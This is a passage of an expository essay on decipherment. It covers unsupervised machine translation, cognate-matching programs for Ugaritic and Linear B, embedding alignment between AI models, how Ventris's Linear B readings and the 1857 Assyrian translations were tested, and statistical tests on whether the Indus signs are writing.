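| Chinese | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 0.6 |

More unpaired text helped only a little. For German and English, a system trained on one million sentences per language scored only about two points lower than one trained on 100 million. A system trained on 50,000 translated sentence pairs, combined with back-translation, beat the one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences per language. This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues' error bound, part of which does not shrink with more text.

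Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, tested the effect of subject matter. Systems trained on United Nations documents in both languages, with no sentence present in both, scored 27.0 for French to English and 21.2 for Russian to English. When ordinary web pages replaced the English documents, the scores fell to 3.9 and 0.7. Systems trained on web text in both languages did reasonably well, so the web pages themselves were not the problem. For Sinhala and Nepali, which actually lack translated text, the scores were 0.2 and 0.4.

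Some results also depended on chance. Marchisio and colleagues ran the mismatched French-English experiment ten times, stopping at the dictionary stage, and checked each dictionary against 2,000 known word pairs. Five runs got fewer than 0.1% right, and the other five got more than 15%. A complete system built after one of the better starts scored 17.4 instead of 3.9. The variation came from randomness in training the embeddings, before any alignment. A researcher studying an unknown language could compare several runs with one another, since failed runs probably produce different dictionaries. But runs might also agree because they share the same mistake.

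Developers have since largely replaced these systems with single networks trained on many languages, and with general-purpose language models. Marchisio and colleagues mention a multilingual network that produced the first good results for Sinhala and Nepali. These models benefit from related languages and from translations in their training text. They suit neglected living languages better than Linear A, which has no known relatives, or whale calls, which nobody has translated.

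### Scripts that scholars can already read

Ancient scripts rarely provide enough text for good word embeddings, so computer scientists have matched spellings instead. They look for cognates, words in related languages that share an ancestor, such as English "hound" and German *Hund*. They have tested this method on scripts that scholars deciphered long ago.

In *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010) applied their method to Ugaritic, a language related to Hebrew. Archaeologists found it on clay tablets in Syria in the late 1920s, and scholars deciphered it within a few years. The paper explains the method with English words written in numerals. Suppose a text contains 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two words both begin with 152, but one ends in 34 and the other in 5. If the language resembles English, those endings could be "-ed" and "-s",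 which gives 3 = e, 4 = d and 5 = s. Then 4352 reads "des_" and is probably "desk", so 2 = k, and the first two words, "_sked" and "_sks", become "asked" and "asks". Guesses about endings help to identify letters, and the letters then help to identify whole words. The program guesses endings and letters at the same time and weighs the guesses by probability.

The method matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to their correct Hebrew counterparts and found the right Hebrew word for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that have a Hebrew cognate. An older method, which treated the script as a simple cipher, correctly matched 22 letters and found 29% of the cognates.

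Snyder and colleagues gave the program a good deal of help. They supplied a Hebrew word list with the prefixes and suffixes marked, the frequencies of those affixes, and a Ugaritic text already divided into words. They designed the program for an alphabetic script and set some of its rules to fit this pair of languages, for instance that Ugaritic has eight more letters than Hebrew. The original decipherers had to work out that the language was Semitic, partly from where the tablets were found. They also had some luck when one of them, Hans Bauer, correctly guessed that a word inscribed on an axe meant "axe", although a colleague later had to correct the sounds he had assigned to it.

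Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, wanted a program that would need less adjustment for each language. They relied on four general patterns in how related languages differ:

- Corresponding letters occur in similar surroundings.
- Letters rarely change order within a cognate.
- Each word usually has at most one partner in the other language.
- Related languages share a substantial number of cognates.

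The program alternates between two steps. First, a neural network learns to predict the spelling of a known word from the spelling of a lost one. Then the program pairs words across the two vocabularies to minimize the total difference between predicted and actual spellings. The network learns from those pairs in the next round.

Luo and colleagues improved on the earlier Ugaritic result by 5.5 percentage points, without using marked prefixes and suffixes. They also made the first automatic attempt at deciphering Linear B, the script of an early form of Greek. In what they call the decipherment scenario, their program matched 67.3% of the Linear B cognates to the correct Greek equivalents.

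However, the test material came from a finished decipherment. Luo and colleagues took 919 pairs of Linear B and Greek words from a modern lexicon, leaving out uncertain translations. They also made a version closer to the historical task, in which scholars compared the script with Greek place names. This version had only 455 names on the Greek side, so about half the Linear B words had no match. Nobody could assemble either list for an unread script. The researchers also adapted the program to Linear B signs, which usually stand for two Greek letters each.

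The choice of Greek helped the program most. The user sets in advance how many word pairs the program must find, so it would return that many for an unrelated language too. A list of apparent cognates is therefore weak evidence that two languages are related. The same caution applies to Tom Di Mino's Semitic reading of Linear A.

### Signals invented by AI agents

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, applied sentence-level methods to a signaling system with no human speakers. They trained pairs of neural networks to play a guessing game. The sender network received a photograph and produced a message of six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver network used the message to pick out the photograph from among ten. The symbols had no preset meanings. After training, the receiver was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar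 the ten photographs were, compared with about 14% for untrained networks.

Levy and colleagues then trained a translation system on the messages and on English captions for the same collection of photographs, without indicating which caption went with which message. They could check the results because they knew which photograph had prompted each message, and people had written five captions for each photograph. They compared each translation with the closest of those five captions.

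Average BLEU scores for the games ranged from 6.1 to 9.2. These are low, but the same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions. Messages from untrained networks scored only 0.07, so the system must have been getting some information from the messages. Levy and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. The best set of translations averaged 0.19, real captions 0.29, and translations of the untrained networks' messages 0.15. By this measure, the best set was less than a third of the way from the untrained networks' translations to real captions.

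The translations usually got the main subject of the photograph right but missed finer detail, and they sometimes added details that weren't there. One began with things that were in the photograph and ended with "and a mouse", which was not. Levy and colleagues think this happened because the captions used in training were all of similar length, so the system kept adding words after it had run out of information. The wording of that caption doesn't show which part came from the message and which part was invented, and someone translating a whale call would have no photograph to check it against.

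This was also an easier problem than translating an animal's signals would be. The English text described the same photographs the networks were communicating about, so the subject matter matched almost perfectly. Even so, each pair of networks had developed its own system. When Levy and colleagues repeated a game from a different random start, different photographs translated well.

### One structure for different AI models

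Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that AI models organize information in similar ways even if they never exchange signals. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation here is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input. According to the hypothesis, representations become more alike as models improve, even when one model learns from images and another from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical description of the world.

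The usual way to test this needs paired inputs, such as pictures with their captions. Researchers find each picture's nearest neighbors in an image model and its caption's nearest neighbors in a text model, then count how many neighbors the two lists share. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of translating one text model's embeddings into another's without any pairs. Conneau and colleagues had done much the same for words, but here each embedding represents a whole passage.

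vec2vec uses neural networks to convert embeddings from each model into a shared space and then into the other model's space. As in the earlier work, discriminators learn to tell converted embeddings from genuine ones, and the converting networks learn to prevent them from doing so. Three further conditions keep the conversion from scrambling the content. An embedding should be unchanged after conversion to the shared space and back, and after conversion to the other model's space and back. Passages should also keep roughly the same similarities to one another.

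Jha and colleagues trained each system on each model's embeddings of a million passages, with no passage in common. They then converted the embeddings of new passages and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the target model. Some pairs of models were so alike that the correct passage came first without conversion. For the other pairs, the unconverted embeddings did no better than chance, but after conversion the correct passage came first 82% to nearly 100% of the time. Training was unstable, so these figures come from the best of several random starts.

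All the training passages came from a single collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The systems still worked well on tweets in most cases, but much less well on medical records. The share of correct first matches fell from 95% to 8% between the models Granite and GTE, and from 84% to 1% between GTR and E5. The average cosine between a converted embedding and the correct one hardly changed, falling only from 0.87 to 0.85 for Granite and GTE. A translation can evidently be close to the correct embedding without identifying the right record, and the average cosine would not reveal this problem.

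### How much the models really agree

More recent work has weakened the original hypothesis but left some evidence for it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores tend to rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have become more alike. When they corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the data to see how high a score could get by chance, most of the apparent agreement in overall shape disappeared. Even image and text models still matched in which items were close neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. They renamed the hypothesis after Aristotle to reflect this narrower claim.

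*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares measures that ignore distance with matched versions that include it, and reaches a similar conclusion, that models agree more on relations than on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the reported link between a model's ability and its similarity to other models appears only with the neighbor-counting measure. This measure is lenient because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, it scores which neighbors two models share without constraining the distances.

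Even so, vec2vec could convert embeddings between several models, which suggests that the models have something in common. Its networks can bend and stretch a space as well as rotate it, so the distances don't need to match exactly. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), attempts the same task with linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends the idea to people. It tests whether a rotation can convert one person's brain responses into another's when the two have looked at different images, and reports finding a shared geometry.

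It is less clear what the models converge on. Huh and colleagues suggested that it is a representation of reality, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that they describe a probability distribution over events in the world. A distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Shared training conditions could also explain some of the similarity. Jha and colleagues' version of the hypothesis covers only models with the same training objective and type of data, and all of their text models learned from human writing.

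### Model concepts and human concepts

These results are encouraging in one way for interpreting models, because if different models group the same texts together, their internal organization is probably not arbitrary, and much of it may follow distinctions that people make in writing. In vec2vec, a converted embedding can also reveal details of an unknown text, such as an email's topic. Researchers can interpret the converted embedding by running English texts of their choice through the second model and comparing the embeddings, which partly substitutes for having a bilingual speaker.

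The results are much weaker evidence about individual features. Rotating a cloud of points changes the points' coordinates but not the distances between them, so two models could have the same distances even if no single unit in one behaved like any unit in the other. Evidence about overall shape cannot show that a particular unit stands for sharks. It might let a researcher find the direction in a second model that corresponds to the "sharks" direction in the first, but if the label was wrong in the first model, it would be equally wrong in the second.

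If many models share a distinction that no human language has a word for, aligning the models would show that they share it, but a researcher would still have to find out what the distinction is.

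## Testing a decipherment on new inscriptions and independent readers

Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered Linear B in 1952, had no bilingual text and had to work out that the script recorded Greek, a fact Luo and colleagues supplied to their program. He expected the language to resemble Etruscan, an ancient language of Italy, and thought Greek unlikely until a few weeks before his solution. Most specialists still accepted his readings within a few years, largely because other people could test them on tablets he had never seen.

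### Sorting the signs before reading them

The Linear B tablets are clay records from Bronze Age palaces at Knossos in Crete and at Pylos and Mycenae on the Greek mainland. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1970) describes what scholars worked out before they could pronounce any of the signs. The script has about 89 signs that occur in groups. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Other signs were pictures of men, horses or wheels, followed by numbers, which showed that the tablets were lists. A word that stood before the sum at the bottom of a list had to mean something like "total". Two words that followed entries for women and had small numbers beside them probably meant "boys" and "girls". Scholars reached these conclusions without knowing how the words sounded, so they could later use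 them to check proposed sounds.

In the 1940s the American scholar Alice Kober showed that the word for "total" had one form in lists of men and another in lists of women. She also found words with three forms, a short one and two longer by one sign. She took these sets, now known as Kober's triplets, as evidence that word endings in the language changed, as in English "box" and "boxes".

Ventris used such endings to sort the signs. For example, Latin *dominus* ("master") has the forms *domini* and *domino*. In a syllabic script, their last signs would stand for *nus*, *ni* and *no*, which have the same consonant but different vowels. If three signs on the tablets replaced one another in this way, they probably shared a consonant. Changes of gender helped identify signs that shared a vowel. *Dominus* and *servus* ("slave") both end in -*us*, and their feminine forms both end in -*a*, so signs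 with the same grammatical function probably had the same vowel. Scribes' corrections also helped. One scribe had begun a name with sign 38 (scholars refer to the signs by number) and then changed it to sign 28, which suggested that the two sounded alike.

In September 1951 Ventris arranged these links in a grid with fifteen rows for consonants and five columns for vowels. He did not yet need to know which consonants or vowels they were. Some signs were in the wrong place, but the grid left him far fewer free choices, because giving a sound to one sign also fixed the consonant of every sign in its row and the vowel of every sign in its column.

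While he worked, he also sent other scholars twenty long notes, 176 pages in all, recording his guesses, including his mistakes and many failed comparisons with Etruscan. Because of these notes, nobody could later suspect him of making a lucky guess and inventing a method afterward to explain it.

### Place-names, and then Greek

In June 1952 Ventris turned to a group of words that included Kober's triplets. The words occurred in lists of very different goods, often in a fixed order, and many appeared at only one palace. He guessed that they were the names of local towns and that the longer forms were adjectives, like "Athenian" from "Athens".

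He started with three sounds. He read sign 08 as *a* because it was very common at the beginning of words, as a plain vowel would be in such a script. Two other signs resembled the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later Cypriot script that scholars could already read. If they had the same sounds, every sign in the first one's row began with *n* and every sign in the second one's column ended in *i*. Sign 30 was in that row and that column, so it had to be *ni*.

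Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbor town near Knossos. A syllabic script would spell it roughly *a-mi-ni-so*, and Ventris found only one suitable word with 08 and 30 in the right places, 08-73-30-12. Sign 73 was already in the *i* column, as *mi* required. Sign 12 then had to be *so*, which gave him the sound of another row and another column. This is part of the grid with those sounds filled in:

| | *i* | *o* | *a* |
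|---|---|---|---|
| ***n*** | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| ***s*** | 41 | 12 | 31 |

Ventris got the sounds of 52 and 41, *no* and *si*, from their positions rather than by guessing. Another common name, 70-52-12, now ended in *o-no-so*, and the obvious reading was Knossos, with 70 as *ko*. The two adjectives formed from Amnisos became *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*. If the scribes left out a final *s*, these were the regular Greek forms, *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*.

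The words for "boys" and "girls" came out as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*. Linguists had already reconstructed the early Greek words for "boy" and "girl" from later dialects as *korwos* and *korwa*. "Total" became *to-so* or *to-sa*, close to the Greek for "so much". Ventris still called the note that set this out "a frivolous digression" and suspected that reading the words as Greek would end in absurdities. One problem was that he had identified a sign added to the ends of words as "and", but couldn't make it fit the Greek word, *te*.

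Ventris announced the Greek solution on BBC radio that summer, after more words had made sense as Greek. Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist who knew the early Greek dialects, spent four days trying the values on the tablets and found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. The two then worked together, and by November they had finished an article that gave values for 65 signs, seven of them marked tentative, and a set of spelling rules.

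Those spelling rules were loose. The scribes used the same signs for *l* and *r*, and the same signs for *k*, *g* and *kh*. They left out certain consonants at the end of a syllable, so *khalkos* ("bronze") became *ka-ko*. By one count, *ka* could stand for as many as seventy syllables. A skeptic could reasonably suspect that such rules would let a reader find Greek in almost any text.

### The tripod tablet

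The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos in 1952, but nobody examined them closely until his team had cleaned them over the winter. In May 1953 he wrote to Ventris that he had tried the proposed values on one of them, now called PY Ta 641. It lists vessels, with a drawing and a number after each entry. These are some of the words, read with Ventris's values:

| Word on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Drawing beside it |
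|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | cauldron on three legs |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | vessel with four handles |
| *ti-ri-o-we* or *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared | vessel with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | without ears | vessel with no handles |

The usual Greek word for the handle of a pot was "ear". Early Greek also had a special ending for two of a thing, and the word for the tripods had that ending, *ti-ri-po-de*, where the number beside them was 2. Blegen asked whether coincidence could be ruled out.

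Any consistent set of sound values, whether Ventris's or not, would preserve part of the pattern, because the same word stands beside every four-handled vessel whatever sounds we give its signs. But a wrong set would also have to turn that word into the Greek for "four-handled", and the others into the Greek for "tripod" and "without handles". The loose spelling makes it easy to find some Greek word that fits a group of signs, but it helps much less here because very few Greek words mean "four-handled". Suppose, generously, that a wrong set had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a suitable word for any one drawing. These three words have few signs in common, so the chance of getting all three would be roughly 1 in 8,000. The word for "three-handled" would then also have to begin with the same two syllables as "tripod", as it does in Greek.

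This was a fully held-out test, because Ventris and Chadwick had fixed the values before anyone read the tablet, and Blegen, who applied them, had not helped to devise them. Ventris had lacked a source of meaning that did not depend on his reading from the beginning, and the drawings provided one. According to *The Pylos Ta Series and the Process of Inventorying Ritual Objects* (2023), scholars still use the tablet to illustrate how Linear B worked.

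The tripod tablet confirmed the Linear B sound values much better than it confirmed a translation of the whole text. Chadwick admits that no known Greek word fitted *qe-to*, the name of some narrow-necked jars, and that the descriptions of the tripods had too many possible translations. One entry has the word ending for two vessels but the numeral 1, which he attributes to a slip by the scribe. Elsewhere he and Ventris misinterpreted a word whose sounds they had read correctly. They first translated part of a chariot's equipment as "fig-wood", which Chadwick later thought should probably be "leather".

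### Beattie's objections

The most serious attack came from Beattie (1956), a professor of Greek who had once taught Chadwick, in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script*. He accepted for the sake of argument that the language was Greek and the signs were syllables, but he distrusted the grid. He also pointed out that readers could not tell which words Ventris had used to obtain the values. If those same words later appeared as evidence for the values, the argument was circular. Ventris died in a car crash that September, so Chadwick replied in *Minoan Linear B*.

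Chadwick conceded that their article had not explained the order of discovery clearly, but he argued that the order no longer mattered. He gave the example of a coded English message of six words: XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, they become "god", "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd". Someone might have started by guessing any of them, but a wrong guess would have turned the rest into nonsense. Linear B words share signs in the same way. He listed eleven, including "reins", "bronze", "herald" and "helmet", in which every sign occurred at least twice and every word suited its context.

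Beattie also argued that the spelling was too ambiguous to read. With seventy options for one sign, a three-sign word might have 343,000 readings. Chadwick answered that most signs had fewer options, that a choice for one sign often ruled out choices for the next, and that the result still had to be a word. A Bronze Age scribe would also have known which words to expect. Another complaint was that nobody would write a word in syllables and then draw it. Chadwick compared this to a check, which gives the amount in both words and figures.

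According to the encyclopedia article *PY Ta 641*, Beattie conceded that the tripod tablet had probably persuaded more classicists than anything else, but he attributed the match between its words and drawings to chance and the many readings that the spelling allowed. This was his weakest point, because the drawings limited which Greek words would fit.

His objection had more force where there were no drawings. Chadwick estimates that at least 65% of the complete words on the tablets are proper names, which do little to rule out a wrong reading. When Beattie said that *qe-ra-di-ri-jo* could not be twisted into Greek, Chadwick proposed *Telandrios*, a name that appears in no Greek text but could have been formed from the words for "far" and "man". That reading may be right, but the evidence for the decipherment has to come from other words.

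Some of the best evidence came from predictions linguists had made long before the decipherment. By comparing related languages, they had concluded that early Greek had a *kw* sound, which later became *t*, *p* or *k*. That explained the word for "and", which Ventris had identified from its position alone. It was written *qe*, an older form of *te* that matches Latin -*que*. The same sign begins *qe-to-ro-we*, and the later Greek word for "four" also begins with *te*. Linguists had also expected the word for "on account of" to contain a *w*, but the tablets have *e-ne-ka* without one.

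### Four sealed translations

A century earlier, scholars had tested their reading of Assyrian by comparing the work of different translators. The Assyrians wrote in cuneiform, wedge-shaped signs pressed into clay, and a single sign could stand for several syllables. Torres Torres (2007), in *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme*, explains that many people therefore doubted the decipherment by Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson, because they thought the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script.

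In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, who studied cuneiform, sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a newly copied inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Rawlinson was going to publish his own translation. Talbot reasoned that if other scholars endorsed it afterwards, skeptics would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority, and that translations made without any contact would be much better evidence. The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert to send sealed translations too. Hincks had time to translate 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert translated 21 from an inferior copy.

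A committee opened the packets in May and compared them passage by passage. The Society later printed the four versions side by side in *Comparative Translations*. We can now set them beside a modern edition, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*. In this passage the king describes an army of 20,000 men under five kings:

| Version | Where the army came from | What was fifty | Earlier kings |
|---|---|---|---|
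| Rawlinson | the Muskayans | years | none dared to fight them |
| Hincks | the Muskians | years | none dared to fight them |
| Talbot | the city of Sirki | years | they had killed the last one |
| Oppert | the land of the Moschi | tribes | not mentioned |
| Oracc | the land Musku | years | none had driven them back |

The examiners found that the translators mostly agreed on what each paragraph was about, and sometimes on the exact words. Rawlinson and Hincks, who had studied the script longest, agreed most closely. In many of the passages where the versions differed most, the translators had marked their own readings as doubtful. For the animals that the king hunted, Rawlinson wrote "wild buffaloes", Hincks wrote "wild elephants", and Talbot left the Assyrian word *amsi* as it was. The versions of one paragraph differed completely. In another, Rawlinson had 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks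 had 300 fugitive female slaves.

The committee called the coincidences remarkable but declined to judge how Hincks and Rawlinson had arrived at their system. One examiner, H. H. Wilson, warned that the translators had read a list of 39 countries almost identically partly because they all used sound values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. Another, Gardner Wilkinson, observed that the translators agreed on numbers, but that the Assyrians had written these with number signs, which could be understood without sounding them out.

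### What agreement can show

Wilson's warning applies to any test of this kind. Agreement between readers supports their method only if they would have agreed less often using a wrong one. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers with a correct method would agree on 80% of passages. If a wrong method left them guessing, they might agree on only 5%, so agreement would be strong evidence for the method. But if they all used the same wrong dictionary, they might agree on 75%, and agreement would be almost no evidence.

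Three of the 1857 translations agree on a mistake. Rawlinson called the land that the invaders occupied Comukha, Talbot called it Kummikhi and Hincks called it Qummukh. Oppert's Dummukh was close. The modern edition on Oracc has Katmuhi, because it gives the first sign a different value, *kat*. A reader in 1857 might have taken the similarity of the three names as confirmation.

The reverse also happened, when the translators understood something about a god's function without being able to pronounce his name. They had four different names, Vul, Yem, Iv and Ao, for the god called Adad in the modern edition. The three who translated the opening lines all connected him with storms or floods, and the modern edition also describes him as storming over hostile regions.

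The trial was prompted by the objection that the ambiguous signs let every reader invent his own text. If that had been true, four people working separately would not have produced translations with the same campaigns in the same order. Their agreement showed that the rules were definite enough for different people to apply, but the rules could still have been wrong. The evidence that they were right came partly from a cliff at Behistun in Iran, where King Darius had recorded his victories in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian, which is closely related to Assyrian. Scholars had finished translating the Persian text by 1846, so they could compare it with the Babylonian.

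The same caution applies to Ventris and Chadwick, who separately suggested the same values for some signs in the summer of 1952. Both men were filling gaps in the same grid with words from the same Greek dictionary, so they might have made the same wrong guesses. Chadwick overlooked this possibility when he reasoned that either the values were right or Ventris had planted the evidence. Two AI models that give a feature the same label might also share a mistake if they learned from much the same text. Agreement is better evidence when the readers come from different traditions or do not know which language they are supposed to find.

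### A mask from Mexico

In 1993 John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman announced in the journal *Science* that they could read Isthmian, an early script from southern Mexico. They took its language to be an ancestor of the Zoquean languages, which people still speak in the region. Ten years later Stephen Houston and Michael Coe tried the proposed readings on an inscribed mask that had not been used in the decipherment. BYU News' *Mesoamerican relic provides new clues mysterious ancient writing system* quotes Coe as calling it a "test case". *BYU archaeologist helps disprove scholars' deciphering claims* (Rice, 2004) reports that Coe concluded the script was still undeciphered and that Houston called the original results "flimsy and unconvincing".

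In 1997, Justeson and Kaufman had published a column of signs recently discovered on the stone monument on which they had based most of their work. They reported that they could make sense of it using the sign values they had already proposed. Their system had therefore passed a test they carried out themselves but failed one carried out by two of their critics.

Neither result is as informative as the tripod tablet. In both cases someone had to judge whether a string of words in a reconstructed language made sense, with no drawings to show what the words ought to mean. Readers can usually find either sense or fault in such a string, depending on whether they are sympathetic or skeptical. A failure could mean that the values are wrong, or that the decipherment is correct but incomplete and the new text uses unfamiliar signs or words. In a fairer trial, both sides would agree beforehand on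 what counts as success, then give the text to specialists in Zoquean who had taken neither side.

The mask did not settle the matter for everyone. Mora-Marín (2018), for example, still relies on the Zoquean reading when he discusses which ancient peoples lent words to their neighbors.

### Waiting for the right find

New evidence for testing a decipherment sometimes comes from an excavation or a museum storeroom. Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos, had a Linear B tablet with drawings of horses' heads. Beside two smaller heads without manes was a word that he could have read, using the Cypriot signs, as *po-lo*. The Greek for "foal" is *polos*, but Evans rejected the idea because he was sure the language was not Greek. In 1955 Chadwick found the tablet's broken left edge among damaged fragments in a museum in Crete. It contained the first word of each line, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which match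 the Greek for "horse" and "ass". *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*, from Cambridge's Faculty of Classics, calls this another dramatic confirmation. Because the two pieces fit together, Chadwick could not have chosen a text to suit the decipherment. The drawings support "horse" better than "ass", however, because the scribe drew both animals alike.

A bilingual inscription can test far more words at once. By the 1930s scholars had partly worked out the hieroglyphs used to write Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia, now Turkey. In the 1940s archaeologists at Karatepe, in southern Turkey, found a long inscription in both these hieroglyphs and Phoenician, which scholars could read. It confirmed much of the earlier work and gave them many new words. But it did not expose every mistake, and in the 1970s scholars were still correcting the sounds assigned to some very common signs. A wrong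 sound can go unnoticed for decades if the word's meaning is right, because the translation is still correct.

Linear Elamite, a script from southern Iran, has a serious proposed decipherment that has yet to receive this kind of confirmation. *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues, 2022) dates the script's use to about 2300–1880 BCE. French excavators first found it in 1903. Several scholars identified a few signs but had too few texts to go further, according to ASOR's *Iran's Linear Elamite Deciphered* (2022). The new attempt began with eight inscribed silver beakers published in 2018. The Elamites also wrote their language in cuneiform at other times, and scholars can read those texts with difficulty, an advantage Ventris lacked at the start.

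Desset and colleagues also report that their values match several that Ferdinand Bork proposed in the early twentieth century, such as *na* and *ši*. The match is mildly encouraging, but they knew of Bork's work, and they use their own decipherment to judge which of his guesses were right.

Other scholars have been cautious. Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?* quotes Manfred Krebernik, who says the system would be innovative "if the recent decipherment is in all details correct". Jacob Dahl and Kathryn Kelley dispute Desset's separate claim that the script descends from the older, still unread Proto-Elamite. The decipherment could be right even if that claim is wrong. *Correcting Misconceptions from a Smithsonian Magazine Article on Linear Elamite Research*, by one of Desset's co-authors, objects that the paper was too new to have caused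 the scholarly debate the magazine described. Discussion of the decipherment continued in May 2026 in the comments on Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026), where one commenter noted how little writing in the script survives.

The published sign values at least make a proper test possible. If excavators find a new inscription with a cuneiform version beside it, or on an object whose owner or contents they can identify independently, anyone can use the values to read the inscription and check the result, as Blegen did in 1953.

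## Control tests that expose false decipherments

Blegen could test Ventris's sign values because his team had dug up a tablet to check them against. Most proposed decipherments have to wait for such a find, which may never come. Researchers can run a negative control immediately, because it only requires material on which the method should fail, such as scrambled text, the wrong language, or signs that never stood for sounds. If the method produces equally good output from that material, output of that quality is not evidence for the original reading. A later section describes a similar test that AI researchers use on neural networks.

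### How a method comes to read anything

A large English word list contains about 1,000 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, so about one random string in 18 is a word. If each sign in an unknown script can stand for either of two letters, and the reader can choose between them each time the sign occurs, then a three-sign inscription has eight possible readings and a 37% chance that at least one is a word. With three possible letters per sign, there are 27 readings and the chance rises to 79%.

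Long words are much harder to match by chance, but a decipherer can avoid them by dividing an inscription into several short ones. She can also supply vowels that the script supposedly leaves out, treat similar sounds as the same, accept rare words and names, and overlook missing grammatical endings. Real scripts do have such features. Linear B's spelling is loose, and Ventris's decipherment was still right. A critic therefore can't dismiss a reading just because its rules are loose, and has to test how good a reading the same rules allow with a wrong key.

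Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel wrote in a 2004 paper on the Indus script that someone who invents enough rules along the way can produce a half-convincing reading of any ancient signs in any language, even if the signs never recorded one. The absurdity becomes obvious only over a large body of inscriptions, when the number of rules becomes unmanageable. They thought this was why people who claim a decipherment tend to publish samples. Farmer (2025) quotes the passage in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, a discussion on a mailing list for scholars of India.

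### Whether the Indus signs are writing

The computer scientist Rajesh Rao gets emails every week from people convinced they have deciphered the Indus script, according to the BBC. In January 2025 the government of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered $1 million for a solution. The script may not represent a language at all.

Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, traces the modern dispute to that same 2004 paper. Farmer, Sproat and Witzel argued that the signs do not record a language at all, partly because the texts are so short and long sequences of signs so rarely recur. Rao and his colleagues answered in 2009 with a statistic called conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who knows the current one:

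H = −Σ p(a, b) × log p(b | a)

Here p(a, b) is the share of neighboring pairs in which sign a comes before sign b, and p(b | a) is the probability of b after a. If four signs always follow one another in the same order, the next sign is certain and H is zero. If the four are equally common and their order is random, H is 2 bits. Languages fall between these extremes, because spelling and grammar limit what can come next without fixing it. Rao and colleagues found that the Indus signs also fall between them.

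The linguist Mark Liberman objected that a process can easily fall in that region without being a language. Sproat gave the example of a source that picks each sign independently but picks some more often than others. Four signs with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, even though their order is random.

In 2014 Sproat proposed a different test. He counted how often a sign's repeats within a text stand side by side. The share was below 10% for the written languages he compared, but 23 out of 40 for the Indus texts, which put them among the non-linguistic systems. Rao and others disputed this test too.

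Specialists still disagree about whether the signs are writing. Parpola (2025), replying in the same discussion as Farmer, maintains that they are, and says he has proposed partly verifiable readings for about two dozen of them in an early relative of Tamil. He also thinks nobody can fully decipher the script from the inscriptions now available.

### An emblem system without a language

Raghavendra invented SIGIL, a sign system for a fictional ancient bureaucracy, to test whether these statistics can distinguish writing from other organized signs. A program assembled 3,000 inscriptions, averaging 4.6 signs, from optional blocks: an opening, a dedication to a god, an office, a list of goods and a closing emblem. One inscription consists of the signs for the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild, grain and the number one, followed by a closing emblem. It records that a potter under that god's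 patronage is entitled to one measure of grain. Every inscription has a stored meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word.

A SIGIL inscription that puts a sign for grain beside a sign for "one" records a fact without recording any particular sentence. As with a road sign, people could put it into words in any language. It may still seem close to writing, because early Mesopotamian accounts also paired goods with numbers. Farmer and his colleagues similarly claimed that the Indus signs did not record language, so a useful statistic would have to detect whether signs record sentences or only facts.

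Raghavendra listed 54 statistical methods that researchers had applied to the Indus signs. Six met his two conditions for exact scoring: he could reproduce the published Indus result, and the source gave a definite rule for interpreting it. He rebuilt another 18 whose publications left out important details, treated 14 as descriptions without a verdict, could not run 10, and excluded six as outside the question.

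SIGIL got the same result as the Indus signs on all six exact tests, but none of the tests identified either set as language, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. Sproat's repetition test classifies both sets as non-linguistic. Two tests detect the direction of writing and correctly find that both sets run from right to left. The other three show only that three standard models of word frequency fit neither set.

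The rebuilt methods bear more directly on the dispute. These are some of their results:

| Measure | Indus signs | SIGIL |
|---|---|---|
| Different signs that make up 80% of text openings | 82 | 39 |
| Different signs that make up 80% of text endings | 23 | 10 |
| Effective choices for a sign, from frequency alone | 68.8 | 64.2 |
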